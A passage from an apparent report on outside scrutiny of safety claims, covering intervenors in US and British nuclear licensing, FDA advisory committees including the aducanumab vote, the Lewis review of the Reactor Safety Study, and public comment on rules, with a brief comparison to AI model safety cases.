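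*Review of ALAB-793* (Fitzgerald, 1985) gave the NRC's commissioners the appeal board's account of the case. In 1982, an NRC team found that contractors had not properly evaluated or certified some of the people who inspected their work. The team saw no serious construction defects, but unqualified inspectors might have missed some. The company therefore asked certified inspectors to repeat a sample of the old inspections, starting with each original inspector's first 90 days. An original inspector passed if the repeat inspections agreed with at least 95% of their objective decisions, such as measurements, and 90% of their visual judgements about welds. This gave the company a direct estimate of the original inspectors' reliability, which reviewers of safety arguments seldom have.

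The board refused the licence a month before the final results arrived. The appeal board agreed that the evidence did not yet justify a licence, but told the board to hold another hearing on the results. At the three contractors, every inspector in the sample passed on objective decisions, but five failed on welds in their first 90 days. Engineers from Sargent & Lundy examined the defects the programme had found and judged that none mattered to the design or to safety. The board reversed its decision in October, and the NRC issued a low-power licence on 31 October.

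The Rockford League told the NRC that nobody would have litigated these deficiencies without its lawyer. That may be true. The NRC's own inspectors had discovered the problem, but the intervenors made the licence depend on solving it. The company also repaired some of the defective work, so the plant itself changed a little. One weakness of the second hearing was that Sargent & Lundy, the plant's own architect-engineer, was in effect judging how much defects in its own project mattered.

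### Yucca Mountain

One lawyer was responsible for much of the success of Byron's opponents. Nevada had a state agency working against the Department of Energy's plan to bury 77,000 tons of radioactive waste at Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles from Las Vegas. The department applied for permission to build the repository in June 2008.

Twelve petitioners submitted 318 contentions, and the licensing boards admitted 299 of them in May 2009 (NRC, *Atomic Safety & Licensing Board Admits Eight Parties, 299 Contentions*, 2009). The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that Nevada wrote 229 of the contentions and that the boards admitted all but seven of these. The newspaper believed the total was a record for an NRC licence review and expected the proceedings to last at least four years.

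A state with its own experts can evidently satisfy the strict rules on contentions. But the other petitioners also got 77 of their 89 contentions admitted. The boards remarked that many contentions were identical or nearly so, so the 299 contentions represent far fewer separate problems. The admission rate also does not show how many of Nevada's objections were correct.

The licensing boards never held an evidentiary hearing on the proposed Yucca Mountain waste repository. In 2010 the Department of Energy asked to withdraw its application as a matter of policy, while conceding that the application was not flawed and the site was not unsafe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensing board that considered the request noted that the work behind the application had reportedly cost more than $10 billion. The board refused to allow the withdrawal, but it suspended the case in 2011 after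 money for the proceeding ran out. A federal court ordered the NRC to resume its work in 2013, and the staff completed their safety evaluation, but the board's case did not resume. Nevada has so far kept the waste out because of politics and money, without having to win any technical argument before the board.

### Sizewell B

Britain held a public inquiry into its first pressurised water reactor, Sizewell B in Suffolk, from January 1983 to March 1985, with 340 days of hearings. Sir Frank Layfield, a planning barrister, presided with the help of technical assessors. Objectors could cross-examine witnesses from the Central Electricity Generating Board, which wanted to build the reactor. Layfield could only make a recommendation to the government, which made the decision.

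The government refused to fund the objectors, so they had to pay their own costs. The board could send lawyers and engineers every day, while the main objectors had to divide the subjects among themselves. Friends of the Earth, for example, concentrated on safety, and the Council for the Protection of Rural England on economics. Safety was also hard to settle at the inquiry because the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, which would license the reactor, had not finished assessing the design.

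Layfield recommended approval in a report published in January 1987. He thought the reactor was likely to be safe enough but left the final judgement to the inspectorate. The government consented in March, and the plant began producing electricity in 1995. The objectors did not stop the plant, but Layfield also asked the Health and Safety Executive to explain publicly what level of nuclear risk it considered tolerable. It did so in 1988, and British regulators later used the same approach for other industries.

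### What a win rate leaves out

The available counts measure very different things, so nobody can combine them into a success rate for intervenors.

| Case | What the figures count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A reactor licence in 1971 | 31 radiological and safety contentions | The board rejected 17 and sent one to a hearing; the intervenors waived three, and the rest concerned core cooling |
| Byron, 1984 | Eight issues decided after a hearing | The intervenors won one, which the board later reversed |
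| Yucca Mountain, 2009 | 318 proposed contentions | The boards admitted 299 and heard evidence on none |

Judges in these cases valued intervenors more highly than the win at Byron would suggest. In the River Bend case of 1974 (ALAB-183), an AEC appeal board wrote that intervenors had first raised many of the substantial safety and environmental issues that the boards had examined, and added that it meant no criticism of the applicants or the staff. The appeal board knew the cases well, but it gave no count and did not estimate how many of those issues the staff would have found anyway.

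Win rates also exclude the problems that companies fix to avoid a hearing. Suppose that companies' draft applications contain 100 serious flaws. Their lawyers expect opposition and get 50 of the flaws fixed before filing. Intervenors find 20 of the remaining 50. The companies amend their applications to fix 12 of these and contest the other eight, where they think they are right. The intervenors win two of the eight, so their win rate is 25%, but the right to a hearing has led to 64 improvements.

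Opponents of nuclear plants can change a design without winning a hearing, as the history of cooling towers shows. In the 1960s, power plants discharged warm water that could harm fish, and utilities resisted paying for towers or ponds to cool it. The AEC said it had no power to require them. According to the NRC's history, utilities found that lawsuits, delays and bad publicity cost them more than the cooling equipment. By 1971, most nuclear plants planned for inland waterways included it. A count of hearings won would leave out almost all of these changes.

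Crediting intervenors with changes that companies make in anticipation of a challenge can also overstate their effect. Some of the 50 early fixes would have happened anyway, because the NRC's staff review every application. A company may agree to an unnecessary change because it is cheaper than arguing. Comparing similar applications with and without a credible threat of intervention would help to separate these effects, but opponents tend to choose the most controversial plants, so the two groups would differ from the start.

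### Cost and delay

Companies have long complained about hearings. The Environmental Law Reporter (1981) described a "licensing logjam" at the NRC and a court decision that seemed likely to make it worse. People living near Three Mile Island, where a reactor had partly melted in 1979, had wanted a hearing before the NRC let the owner release radioactive gas. The court ruled that the NRC must hold a requested hearing before it amended any licence. Congress responded in 1983 by letting the NRC put an amendment into effect before holding the hearing if the amendment involved no significant hazard.

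The NRC estimates that all sides together would spend about $4 million on each proceeding under the old rules, a small fraction of the price of a large reactor. Delay can cost far more. If a company has borrowed $5 billion at 8% to build a plant, each month the finished plant stands idle costs about $33 million in interest. If it has spent only $200 million on design and preparation, a month of delay costs about $1.3 million at the same rate.

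The timing of a hearing matters more to the company than its length. Byron's owner needed an operating licence for a plant it had already built, so its opponents had their hearing when delay was most expensive. The low-power licence came 15 days after the board's approval, which suggests that the plant was waiting for the board by October 1984, though it does not show that the plant had been ready since January. A company can now get a single licence to build and operate a reactor, and most of the argument takes place before construction.

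The NRC acknowledges that boards have sometimes greatly exceeded its old, non-binding schedules. But boards spent much of that time waiting for the staff's review, and construction has caused much longer delays. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia received their licences in 2012 and started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. Their cost rose from roughly $14 billion to more than $30 billion, and a faster hearing would have saved little of that increase. The AEC kept licensing reactors during the core cooling hearing, which lasted almost two years.

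Whether a hearing is worth its cost depends on what it prevents. If a severe accident would cost $200 billion, a $4 million hearing would pay for itself by reducing the chance of one over the plant's lifetime by one in 50,000. If the hearing also kept a finished plant idle for nine months, at a cost of $300 million, the reduction would have to be about one in 670, which is a lot to expect from a hearing about one plant. A hearing on a general rule, such as the one on core cooling, can benefit dozens of reactors.

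### Money for intervenors

The core cooling intervenors were lucky to have the volunteers they did. Kendall had inherited wealth and a professor's salary, but his teaching and research still kept him away from most of the hearing. This is one reason Ford, who had never studied physics at college, did so much of the technical questioning.

American agencies have generally left intervenors to pay for themselves. Environmental Law Reporter's *Agency Funding of Indigent Public Interest Intervenors in Administrative Proceedings* describes a New York county planning board that opposed a power line in 1971 and asked for its lawyers' fees and expert witness costs. The Federal Power Commission said it had no legal authority to pay, and a federal appeals court refused to make either the commission or the utility do so.

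The NRC considered its own programme to fund intervenors and decided against it in 1976. Since the early 1980s, Congress has used its spending laws to bar the NRC from paying intervenors' expenses, and it made the ban permanent in 1993. Supporters of the ban object to taxpayers paying for opposition to projects that the government may favour. Agency funding also has a practical problem, since an agency that chooses which of its critics to fund can favour the mild ones.

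Canada deals with that problem by having a committee from outside the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, rather than the commission's staff, review funding applications and recommend who should receive money. The commission has run a participant funding programme since 2011. Members of the public, Indigenous nations and other groups can apply for money to review a company's documents, hire experts and appear at a hearing.

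In Canada, however, funded participants have weaker procedural rights than the core cooling intervenors had. They usually make a written submission and a short presentation, and the commissioners ask most of the questions. A hydrologist with a grant can explain why a flood study is wrong, but normally cannot cross-examine the engineer who wrote it at length. American intervenors may have the right to a trial-like hearing but be unable to afford expert help. Nevada had both funding and procedural rights at Yucca Mountain, but the case stopped before anyone could see what difference they made.

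## Expert advisory committees

Intervenors in a nuclear hearing must find their own experts and argue to be admitted, but an agency can also invite critics itself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell, has about thirty advisory committees of outside experts, which give it public but non-binding advice. Committee members can question a drug company's evidence without hiring a lawyer or getting a contention admitted. However, the FDA usually decides whether to hold a meeting, whom to invite and what to ask.

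### Choosing and screening the members

GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how the FDA fills its advisory committees. The agency asks for nominations in the Federal Register and appoints standing members for up to four years. The health secretary and the FDA commissioner can also appoint members directly. Each of the two committees that review opioids has eleven regular voting seats, one of them for a consumer representative, and may have a non-voting member from industry. The FDA can add temporary members with expertise in the subject of a particular meeting.

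These temporary seats would be an easy way to pack a panel, but one study found little sign of packing. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined 88 drug meetings, in which temporary members filled half of the seats. Their majority view matched the FDA's later decision in 88% of meetings, compared with 81% for permanent members. Chance could explain that gap, but the study was too small to rule out packing.

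Before a meeting, members list on a confidential form any investments, grants and contracts that relate to the topic, including those of a spouse or dependent child. Federal law generally bars members from meetings that could affect their financial interests. FDA staff also look for "appearance issues", circumstances that might make a reasonable person doubt a member's impartiality, such as a close relationship with someone at the company.

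If the staff find a problem, they can exclude the member or decide that the FDA needs the member's expertise. To keep a member with a financial conflict, the FDA must grant a waiver and, at least 15 days before the meeting, publish the size of the interest and its reasons for granting the waiver. To keep a member with an appearance issue, the FDA must grant an authorisation, which it generally may not disclose.

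For 17 meetings on opioids and other painkillers between June 2018 and May 2025, the FDA sent 496 invitations. Its screening for conflicts of interest led to 15 recusals, one waiver and seven authorisations. The waiver went to a member who owned $25,000 to $50,000 of shares in two competing firms when the panel considered an injection for leg pain from a slipped disc. The FDA noted that the shares made up less than 5% of the member's investments outside property. The cancer committee received 24 waivers over roughly the same period, more than any other drug committee, perhaps because so many leading cancer specialists work with companies.

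The screening has gaps. The industry representative is exempt, though the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced in April 2025 that the agency would remove such representatives where the law allowed. Members of the public who speak at a meeting do not have to disclose who paid for their travel. Several speakers at the 17 meetings volunteered that the drug's maker had paid for their travel or asked them to come.

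In 2019 the FDA also withdrew its guidance on how it judges members' financial conflicts. A law had required a replacement for more than 13 years, but the FDA had not issued one by March 2026, according to GAO. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the FDA applies a consistent standard, although they can count the waivers.

### From the briefing to the vote

The company and the FDA's reviewers normally each write a briefing document that sets out the evidence and their view of it. Committee members receive both documents first, and the FDA usually posts them online two working days before the meeting. The FDA's reviewers can reanalyse the company's raw data, so the committee starts with a critique by people who have seen far more than the outside team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case.

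At the meeting, the company and the FDA's reviewers present their cases, and the members question both. Anyone may ask to speak during a public session, and patients often do. The members then discuss the FDA's questions and vote by pressing buttons simultaneously, so that nobody can follow an eminent colleague. Afterwards, each member explains their vote for the record. The meeting usually takes a day or less, which leaves no time for long cross-examinations like those in the hearing on emergency core cooling.

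The wording of the question put to an advisory committee can decide its answer. If the FDA regulated pressure cookers and asked a panel whether a valve had passed five hundred cycles, the panel would have to say yes if it had. The same panel could still say no when asked whether the manufacturer had shown that the valve works in a kitchen.

The panel's vote is not binding. Drug law gives the responsible official 90 days to review the panel's recommendations and tell those affected what the FDA has decided, or why it has not yet decided. The official must also record the reasons for the decision, but need not answer each of the members' objections. Stakeholders have asked the FDA to explain its reasons publicly whenever it departs from a panel's advice, according to Citeline's *Advisory Committees*, a trade publication's report on proposals for reform.

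### Aducanumab

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, tested it in two large trials of the same design and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. That October, after analysing more data, Biogen announced that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% less than those on placebo. In the other trial, high-dose patients had done slightly worse than those on placebo.

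The FDA took the drug to its committee on neurological drugs on 6 November 2020. Biogen and the FDA had written a joint briefing document in place of the usual two, in which the FDA's clinical reviewers argued that the successful trial was persuasive. The agency's statistician disagreed in a review attached to the document. The committee voted on four questions.

| Question, in short | Yes | No | Uncertain |
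|---|---|---|---|
| Does the successful trial, viewed without regard to the failed one, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does a small early trial support that conclusion? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Taking everything together, is it reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

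The first question asked the members to ignore the most important reason to doubt Biogen's evidence, which was that an identical trial had failed. Scott Emerson, a biostatistician on the panel, compared Biogen's analysis to firing a shotgun at a barn and then painting a target around the holes.

The FDA approved aducanumab on 7 June 2021, although the advisory committee's members had said that Biogen had not shown a benefit to patients. It used accelerated approval, which does not require a company to show a benefit before the drug is approved. The FDA can instead approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a substitute measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and the company must then confirm the benefit in a later trial. For aducanumab, the substitute measure was the removal of amyloid. The committee had not voted on whether amyloid was a good substitute,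 and an FDA official had told the members the previous November that the agency was not using it as one.

Three committee members, Joel Perlmutter, David Knopman and Aaron Kesselheim, resigned within days. Knopman had missed the November meeting because he had worked on one of the trials, which shows that strict screening can exclude panel members with relevant experience. Kesselheim called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

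Biogen priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year and later halved the price. Several large hospitals refused to give the drug, and in April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to pay for it only in clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial. The company said it was changing its priorities and had no new concerns about safety or effectiveness.

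The committee did not influence the FDA's decision, but its public vote probably made it easier for hospitals and Medicare to refuse aducanumab. The drug's commercial failure does not prove that it didn't work. Two similar antibodies later slowed decline modestly in large trials, and in 2023 a committee unanimously endorsed the evidence for one of them, lecanemab. The 2020 committee had found only that Biogen's claim was unsupported, and no later trial of aducanumab provided the missing evidence.

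### How often the FDA follows the vote

The FDA usually follows its advisory committees' recommendations. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, examined all 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015, including those on medical devices. The FDA departed from the committee's advice in 22% of cases, and in three quarters of these it was more restrictive than the committee. It departed more often when the committee was divided. Departures were no more common when members had conflicts of interest, but this does not show whether the conflicts affected the members' votes.

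In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng, Kesselheim and colleagues (2023) examined votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021 and found that the FDA followed 262 of 298, or 88%. But when the FDA disagreed with a panel about a new drug, it had usually approved the drug after the panel voted against it, which seems to contradict the earlier study.

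The length of follow-up explains most of the difference. Zhang and colleagues counted decisions made within a year of the vote, whereas Daval and colleagues also counted later decisions, up to November 2022. Their figures for new drugs allow a comparison of the two methods.

| | One year after the vote | By 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved after a vote in favour | 127 of 149 | 142 of 147 |
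| Not approved after a vote against | 58 of 66 | 40 of 60 |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was stricter than the panel | 22 of 30 | 5 of 25 |

The later column leaves out eight votes that the panels replaced with a second vote. After one year the FDA was the stricter party in 73% of disagreements, close to Zhang's figure. Over the following years it approved many of the remaining drugs from both groups. When the FDA approved a drug that a panel had voted against, the median time from vote to approval was almost two years, so companies often had time to produce new evidence. A late approval therefore does not necessarily mean that the FDA ignored its advisers.

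The FDA rarely asked its advisers to vote again, however, and only eight votes in the study were repeats. In six of them, a panel that had opposed a drug changed its mind, and the FDA approved all eight drugs. One of the six was lorcaserin, a weight-loss pill. When the panel voted against it in 2010, its concerns included tumours in rats. The maker withdrew the pill in 2020, after a large trial found slightly more cancers among people who took it. The agreement rate measures whether the FDA followed its advisers, not whether they were right, so the panel's first vote on lorcaserin does not count in its favour.

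The FDA has also been consulting its advisory committees less often. Daval and colleagues counted a peak of 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* reports that the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 55% to 6% over a similar period.

### The committees in 2025 and 2026

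BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports a calculation by the investment bank Jefferies that the FDA went against three of seven panel votes that year. The FDA approved two cancer drugs, Zusduri and Blenrep, that panels had opposed. It also rejected the slipped-disc injection for which it had granted the conflict waiver, although the panel had supported the treatment. Jefferies calculated that the FDA went against 16% of votes between 2020 and 2024. If that rate still applied, three or more departures in seven votes would happen by chance about 9% of the time, so the 2025 figure is only weak evidence that the FDA had become more willing to overrule its panels.

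That September, George Tidmarsh, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, said he was considering abandoning meetings on individual drugs, which he called redundant and a tremendous amount of work for the company and the agency. He later appeared to retreat from this and left in November, but no panel considered a drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026. Another senior official complained that members do not do their homework, according to Citeline's *US Advisory Committees*. The workload is a reasonable objection to holding a meeting on a straightforward drug, but a poor reason to skip one when the FDA's own reviewers disagree with each other, as they did over aducanumab.

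In the summer of 2025, the FDA also tried a substitute for advisory committees, holding "expert panels" on antidepressants in pregnancy and on hormone therapy for menopause. FDA officials say these panels are not subject to the law on advisory committees. Critics found both panels one-sided. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research nonprofit, told BioSpace that the organisers did not seem to want "any real difference of opinion".

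When drug meetings resumed on 30 April 2026, the cancer committee considered two AstraZeneca drugs. McKenzie reports in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* that the committee voted seven to one for extending the use of Truqap to a form of prostate cancer, and six to three against camizestrant, a breast cancer drug. In the camizestrant trial, doctors switched patients to the new drug when a blood test found a resistance mutation, without waiting for the cancer to grow. The cancer took longer to progress, but the committee was not convinced that switching early gave patients a clinically meaningful benefit.

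The FDA (2026) granted camizestrant accelerated approval on 4 September. It conceded that nobody had yet confirmed that switching early brings a clinically meaningful benefit, and required further studies to test this. As with aducanumab, the FDA approved the drug while sharing the doubt behind the panel's vote.

Committees have met more often since April. In June, advisers unanimously supported a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had refused earlier in the year to review, as Alvarado (2026) reports in *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*. In September, medical device advisers backed a blood test for many cancers but warned that it should not replace recommended screening, according to Kelly (2026) in *Grail multicancer detection test wins FDA advisers’ backing*.

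A panel can also be less cautious than the agency's scientists. In July, advisers narrowly recommended easier access to several peptides popular with wellness influencers, although government scientists had warned that nobody had shown them to be safe or effective (Associated Press' *FDA panel narrowly backs unapproved peptide drugs favored by RFK Jr* (2026)). The week before, FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's newsletter *This Week at FDA*.

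On 30 September the FDA (2026) called the committees a "cornerstone" of its work and began a national search for new members. It is too early to say whether this support will last. FDA Commissioner Makary resigned in May, and his acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, left on 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, 2026).

### Agreement and influence

An agency can follow nearly all of its advisers' votes without being influenced by them. Suppose an agency writes down a provisional decision on each of 100 drugs before its panels meet. The panels' votes match 80 of these decisions, and the agency changes its mind on eight of the other 20, so it follows 88 votes. A second agency initially agrees with 50 of its panels' 100 votes and changes its mind on 38 of the others. It also follows 88 votes, but its panels may have changed almost five times as many decisions.

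Panels and agencies often agree simply because they have read the same evidence. In July 2026 an FDA panel decided that Capricor had not proved the benefits of its cell therapy for a muscle-wasting disease (Fidler 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). The FDA agreed with the panel and rejected the therapy in November. But the agency accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations" that had compromised the company's findings (Wu 2026, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*), so it might well have rejected the therapy whatever the panel had decided.

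The case of Replimune's melanoma treatment is better evidence of influence, because the FDA had already put its position on record by rejecting the treatment twice. Its advisers then voted ten to three that the trial results were interpretable and clinically meaningful (Carey, *Replimune's RP-1 for melanoma wins over FDA adcom*). The FDA granted accelerated approval in August 2026, although its own scientists had argued against the evidence (Gardner, 2026, *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug*). The panel may not have caused the reversal, since the FDA's leadership had changed that spring and the new leaders might have approved the treatment anyway.

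An agency can also raise its agreement rate by not asking for advice it expects to dislike. Daval's study shows that the FDA seldom reconvened its advisers before controversial reversals, but it contains no evidence about the reason. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review of the research, nevertheless cites the study as showing that the FDA avoids reconvening them to protect its reputation. The FDA's briefing documents often reveal which way its reviewers lean before a meeting. Comparing those views with the vote and the final decision would measure the advisers' influence better than the agreement rate does.

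### A committee the agency cannot skip

The Atomic Energy Act requires the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to review every application to build or operate a power reactor and to publish a report, so the committee does not need an invitation. The NRC's commissioners appoint up to fifteen members for four-year terms. The committee is independent of the agency's staff and reports directly to the commissioners. Unlike a licensing board, it can examine any safety issue in an application, whether or not anyone has objected.

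Congress gave the committee these powers because the NRC's predecessor, the AEC, had ignored its advice. In June 1956 the committee wrote to the AEC that too little was known to be sure that a fast breeder reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The AEC kept the letter from the public and issued a construction permit two months later. In 1957 Congress made the committee a statutory body and made its reports public. The reactor, Fermi 1, partly melted in 1966 after a loose metal plate blocked its coolant, though it released little radiation.

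The committee's subcommittees question the applicant and the NRC's staff, mostly in public. The full committee then agrees on a letter, and members who disagree can add their own comments. Unlike with a yes-or-no vote, the committee can use the letter to explain which problems matter and what would fix them. The NRC's staff customarily reply in writing, but the commissioners can still license a reactor against the committee's advice.

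Executive Order 14300, which set the NRC's new licensing deadlines in May 2025, also required the agency to cut the committee's personnel and functions to the legal minimum. The committee's reviews must now focus on issues that are "unique, novel and noteworthy". According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, a web page last updated in March 2026, the legal minimum is reviewing new reactors and proposed safety standards. The commissioners can refer other matters to the committee, but it no longer has a general role in reviewing work such as licence renewals.

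Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Government Executive (2025) that the NRC had enlarged the committee to deal with new designs and would now have to shed members. The NRC's *ACRS Full Committee and Subcommittee Structure* (2026) lists the areas of expertise the committee needs, from liquid fuels and earthquakes to digital controls and human error, and a smaller group will find it harder to cover them all. Concentrating on novel issues is a sensible use of scarce experts. But people assumed the Nimrod was safe because of its long service, and a committee that seldom looks at old reactors could miss a similar mistake.

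### The Lewis committee and the Reactor Safety Study

A temporary panel carried out the most effective reactor review of the 1970s. In 1972 the AEC had commissioned a study of how likely a serious reactor accident was and how many people it would kill. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the study, and the NRC published it in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, or WASH-1400.

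Rasmussen's team began with events such as a broken pipe and drew a branching diagram of what would follow if each safety system worked or failed. The team estimated how often each system would fail and multiplied the probabilities along each branch. It put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year and expected most meltdowns to kill few people or none.

Most readers saw only the executive summary, which compared the risk from 100 reactors with other dangers. It put an American's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion, compared with one in 4,000 for a car accident. It rated a reactor accident that killed a thousand people about as likely as a meteorite strike that did so. These comparisons counted deaths soon after an accident but left out deaths from cancer years later.

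Morris Udall, a congressman whose subcommittee had held hearings on the study, pressed the NRC for an independent review. In 1977 the NRC appointed a group of seven led by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California. The group included Frank von Hippel, who had criticised the AEC over emergency core cooling, and Herbert Kouts, who had run the government's reactor safety research while Rasmussen's team was working on the study. A strict conflict-of-interest rule would have excluded Kouts, but his presence made it hard to dismiss the group's criticisms as coming from opponents.

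The group reported in September 1978. It praised the study's method and wanted the NRC to use it more widely. It could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. The study's team had too little data on some failures and had used poor statistics. It had also struggled to account for common causes of failure, such as a fire that disables several safety systems at once. If two systems each fail once in a hundred demands, multiplying the two rates gives one joint failure in 10,000 demands. But if a fire that disables both accompanies one demand in a thousand, the joint failure rate is about eleven in 10,000.

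The group also found the study so hard to follow that readers could not trace its calculations, and said it did not properly address some sound criticisms of the draft. It called the executive summary a poor description of the full report.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary. It said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable and agreed that the original peer review had been inadequate. This was a much fuller answer than the FDA gave its advisers on aducanumab. The Lewis group had more than a year and could examine the whole study, whereas the FDA's panel had one day and questions the agency had written. Congress was also waiting for the NRC's reply. The NRC could withdraw its endorsement of a summary without closing any reactors, while the FDA would have had to refuse a drug that many patients wanted.

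The NRC acted less on the group's constructive advice. The full study had found that small leaks and human errors contributed a great deal to the risk of a meltdown, and the group wanted the NRC to use such findings in deciding what to inspect and regulate. Many NRC staff instead took the January statement as a reason to avoid probability estimates altogether. Ten weeks later, a valve at Three Mile Island stuck open, the operators misread the leak and turned down the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

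## Public comment on technical safety findings

The FDA usually decides whether to consult its advisory committees, but federal agencies must invite the public to comment on most of the rules they propose. Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out this procedure, called notice and comment. Commenters don't need legal standing, a lawyer or a personal invitation, and they can comment by email.

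### From proposal to final rule

Suppose an agency wants every pressure cooker sold in the United States to have a valve that has passed five hundred heating cycles in water. It first publishes a notice in the Federal Register. The Administrative Procedure Act requires the notice to cite the agency's legal authority and to give either the proposed text or a description of the issues. Agencies now usually go further and publish a full draft with their reasoning and evidence, according to *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee, 2019).

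Anyone may then comment, including companies, foreign governments and other federal agencies, usually for 30 to 60 days. For example, a cook might write that lentil skins clog pressure cooker valves that work in water, and attach her test results for twenty valves. The agency must consider her comment and, if it is significant, answer it when it publishes the final rule, but it does not have to change the rule. A comment is significant if it raises a point that, if true, could be a reason to change the rule. The agency does not have to answer a letter saying only that pressure cookers are frightening. The same duty applies when an agency amends or repeals a rule (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2025).

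If an agency ignores a comment, somebody harmed by the rule can sue. The court reviews whether the agency acted arbitrarily, based on the material the agency had when it decided. It can send the rule back for a better explanation or strike it down. Courts generally refuse to hear objections that nobody raised during the comment period, so opponents often write their comments with a lawsuit in mind. Governing for Impact's *Writing Adverse Comments* (2026) is a guide to writing such comments.

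In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a major rule for its challengers while their case continued, because five justices thought the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had probably failed to give a reasoned answer to public comments. The rule set pollution limits for industry in 23 states together, and commenters had asked whether the limits would still make sense if some states dropped out. The four dissenters doubted that anyone had clearly raised this objection.

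The procedure covers general rules. When an agency decides whether one company may sell one product, the Act normally treats the decision as an order, which does not require public comment. The cook could comment on a standard for all valves, but she would have no right to comment on the approval of a single manufacturer's cooker. Drug approvals work this way, and the FDA keeps most of a company's application confidential during review. Other laws sometimes let the public take part in such decisions, as the Atomic Energy Act does for reactors. A safety case for one AI model is more like a drug application than a general rule. If Congress required such cases, the public might be able to comment on the standard but not on whether a particular model met it.

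### Why agencies must show their data

In December 1971 the EPA limited the dust from new cement kilns to 0.30 pounds per ton of raw material. It relied partly on a test at a plant in Pennsylvania, which had measured 0.202 pounds. The EPA had published only a summary of this test, and the cement companies did not receive the details until April 1972. One company gave them to Ralph Striker, an engineer who had designed emission controls for cement plants. He concluded that the testers had sampled the dust badly and that the true figure was about 0.404 pounds. If he was right, the kiln had exceeded the limit, and the test was not evidence that companies could meet it.

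Striker's analysis is an undermining defeater, and nobody could have produced it from the summary. The court hearing the companies' challenge sent it to the EPA, which added it to the file without replying. The D.C. Circuit therefore sent the standard back again in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), holding that an agency may not base a rule on crucial data that only the agency has seen. The court did not require the agency to answer every complaint about its tests, because a commenter has to show why an error might matter, as Striker had done by recalculating the result.

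The court did not decide whether Striker was right. The EPA later kept the 0.30-pound limit but loosened a separate limit on the opacity of the kilns' smoke from 10% to 20%. The same court upheld the standards in 1975.

The second case was about smoked fish, which can carry the bacteria that cause botulism. In 1969 the FDA proposed that processors heat all smoked fish to 180°F for half an hour, with a salt content of 3.5%. Nova Scotia Food Products, a smoked-fish company, commented that this heat would destroy some kinds of fish. The federal Bureau of Commercial Fisheries suggested lower temperatures combined with nitrite and salt, which the FDA already allowed for chub. The FDA adopted its rule in 1970 without properly answering either comment.

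Another comment, from the National Fisheries Institute, a trade association, did change the rule. It suggested an alternative of 150°F for half an hour with 5% salt, until researchers had worked out separate figures for each species. The FDA put those numbers into the final rule but made the alternative permanent, and it never set the separate figures that the institute and others had wanted.

Nova Scotia did not comply, and the government took it to court in 1976. The company did not see the research behind the rule until then. It wanted to argue that scientists had injected ground fish with millions of spores, far more than occur in nature. This would have been an undercutting defeater, because the results could be accurate and still reveal little about ordinary fish. The trial judge excluded the evidence because it had not been presented to the FDA, and the appeals court agreed. The company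 therefore lost its chance to make the argument because the FDA had kept the research secret.

The company still won in *United States of America v. Nova Scotia Food Products Corp* (1977). The Second Circuit held the rule invalid for hot-smoked whitefish that was not vacuum-packed, because the FDA had concealed its research and left vital questions unanswered. The judges noted that all eight recorded cases of botulism from smoked whitefish involved vacuum packs, which the industry had since abandoned. But they did not find that the company's process was safe. Even a correct safety rule can be struck down for a procedural fault, and consumers then lose its protection until the agency replaces it.

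Agencies' duty to disclose data may not last. Brooker (2020) describes the objections of Brett Kavanaugh and two law professors, Jack Beermann and Gary Lawson, who think the *Portland Cement* decision has a weak legal basis. Kavanaugh objected as an appeals judge and now sits on the Supreme Court. The text of the Administrative Procedure Act does not mention disclosing data, and in 1978 the Supreme Court told judges to stop adding procedures to the Act. The practical argument for disclosure is still strong, since a technical comment is of little use if its author has not seen the test.

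### Who comments, and what changes

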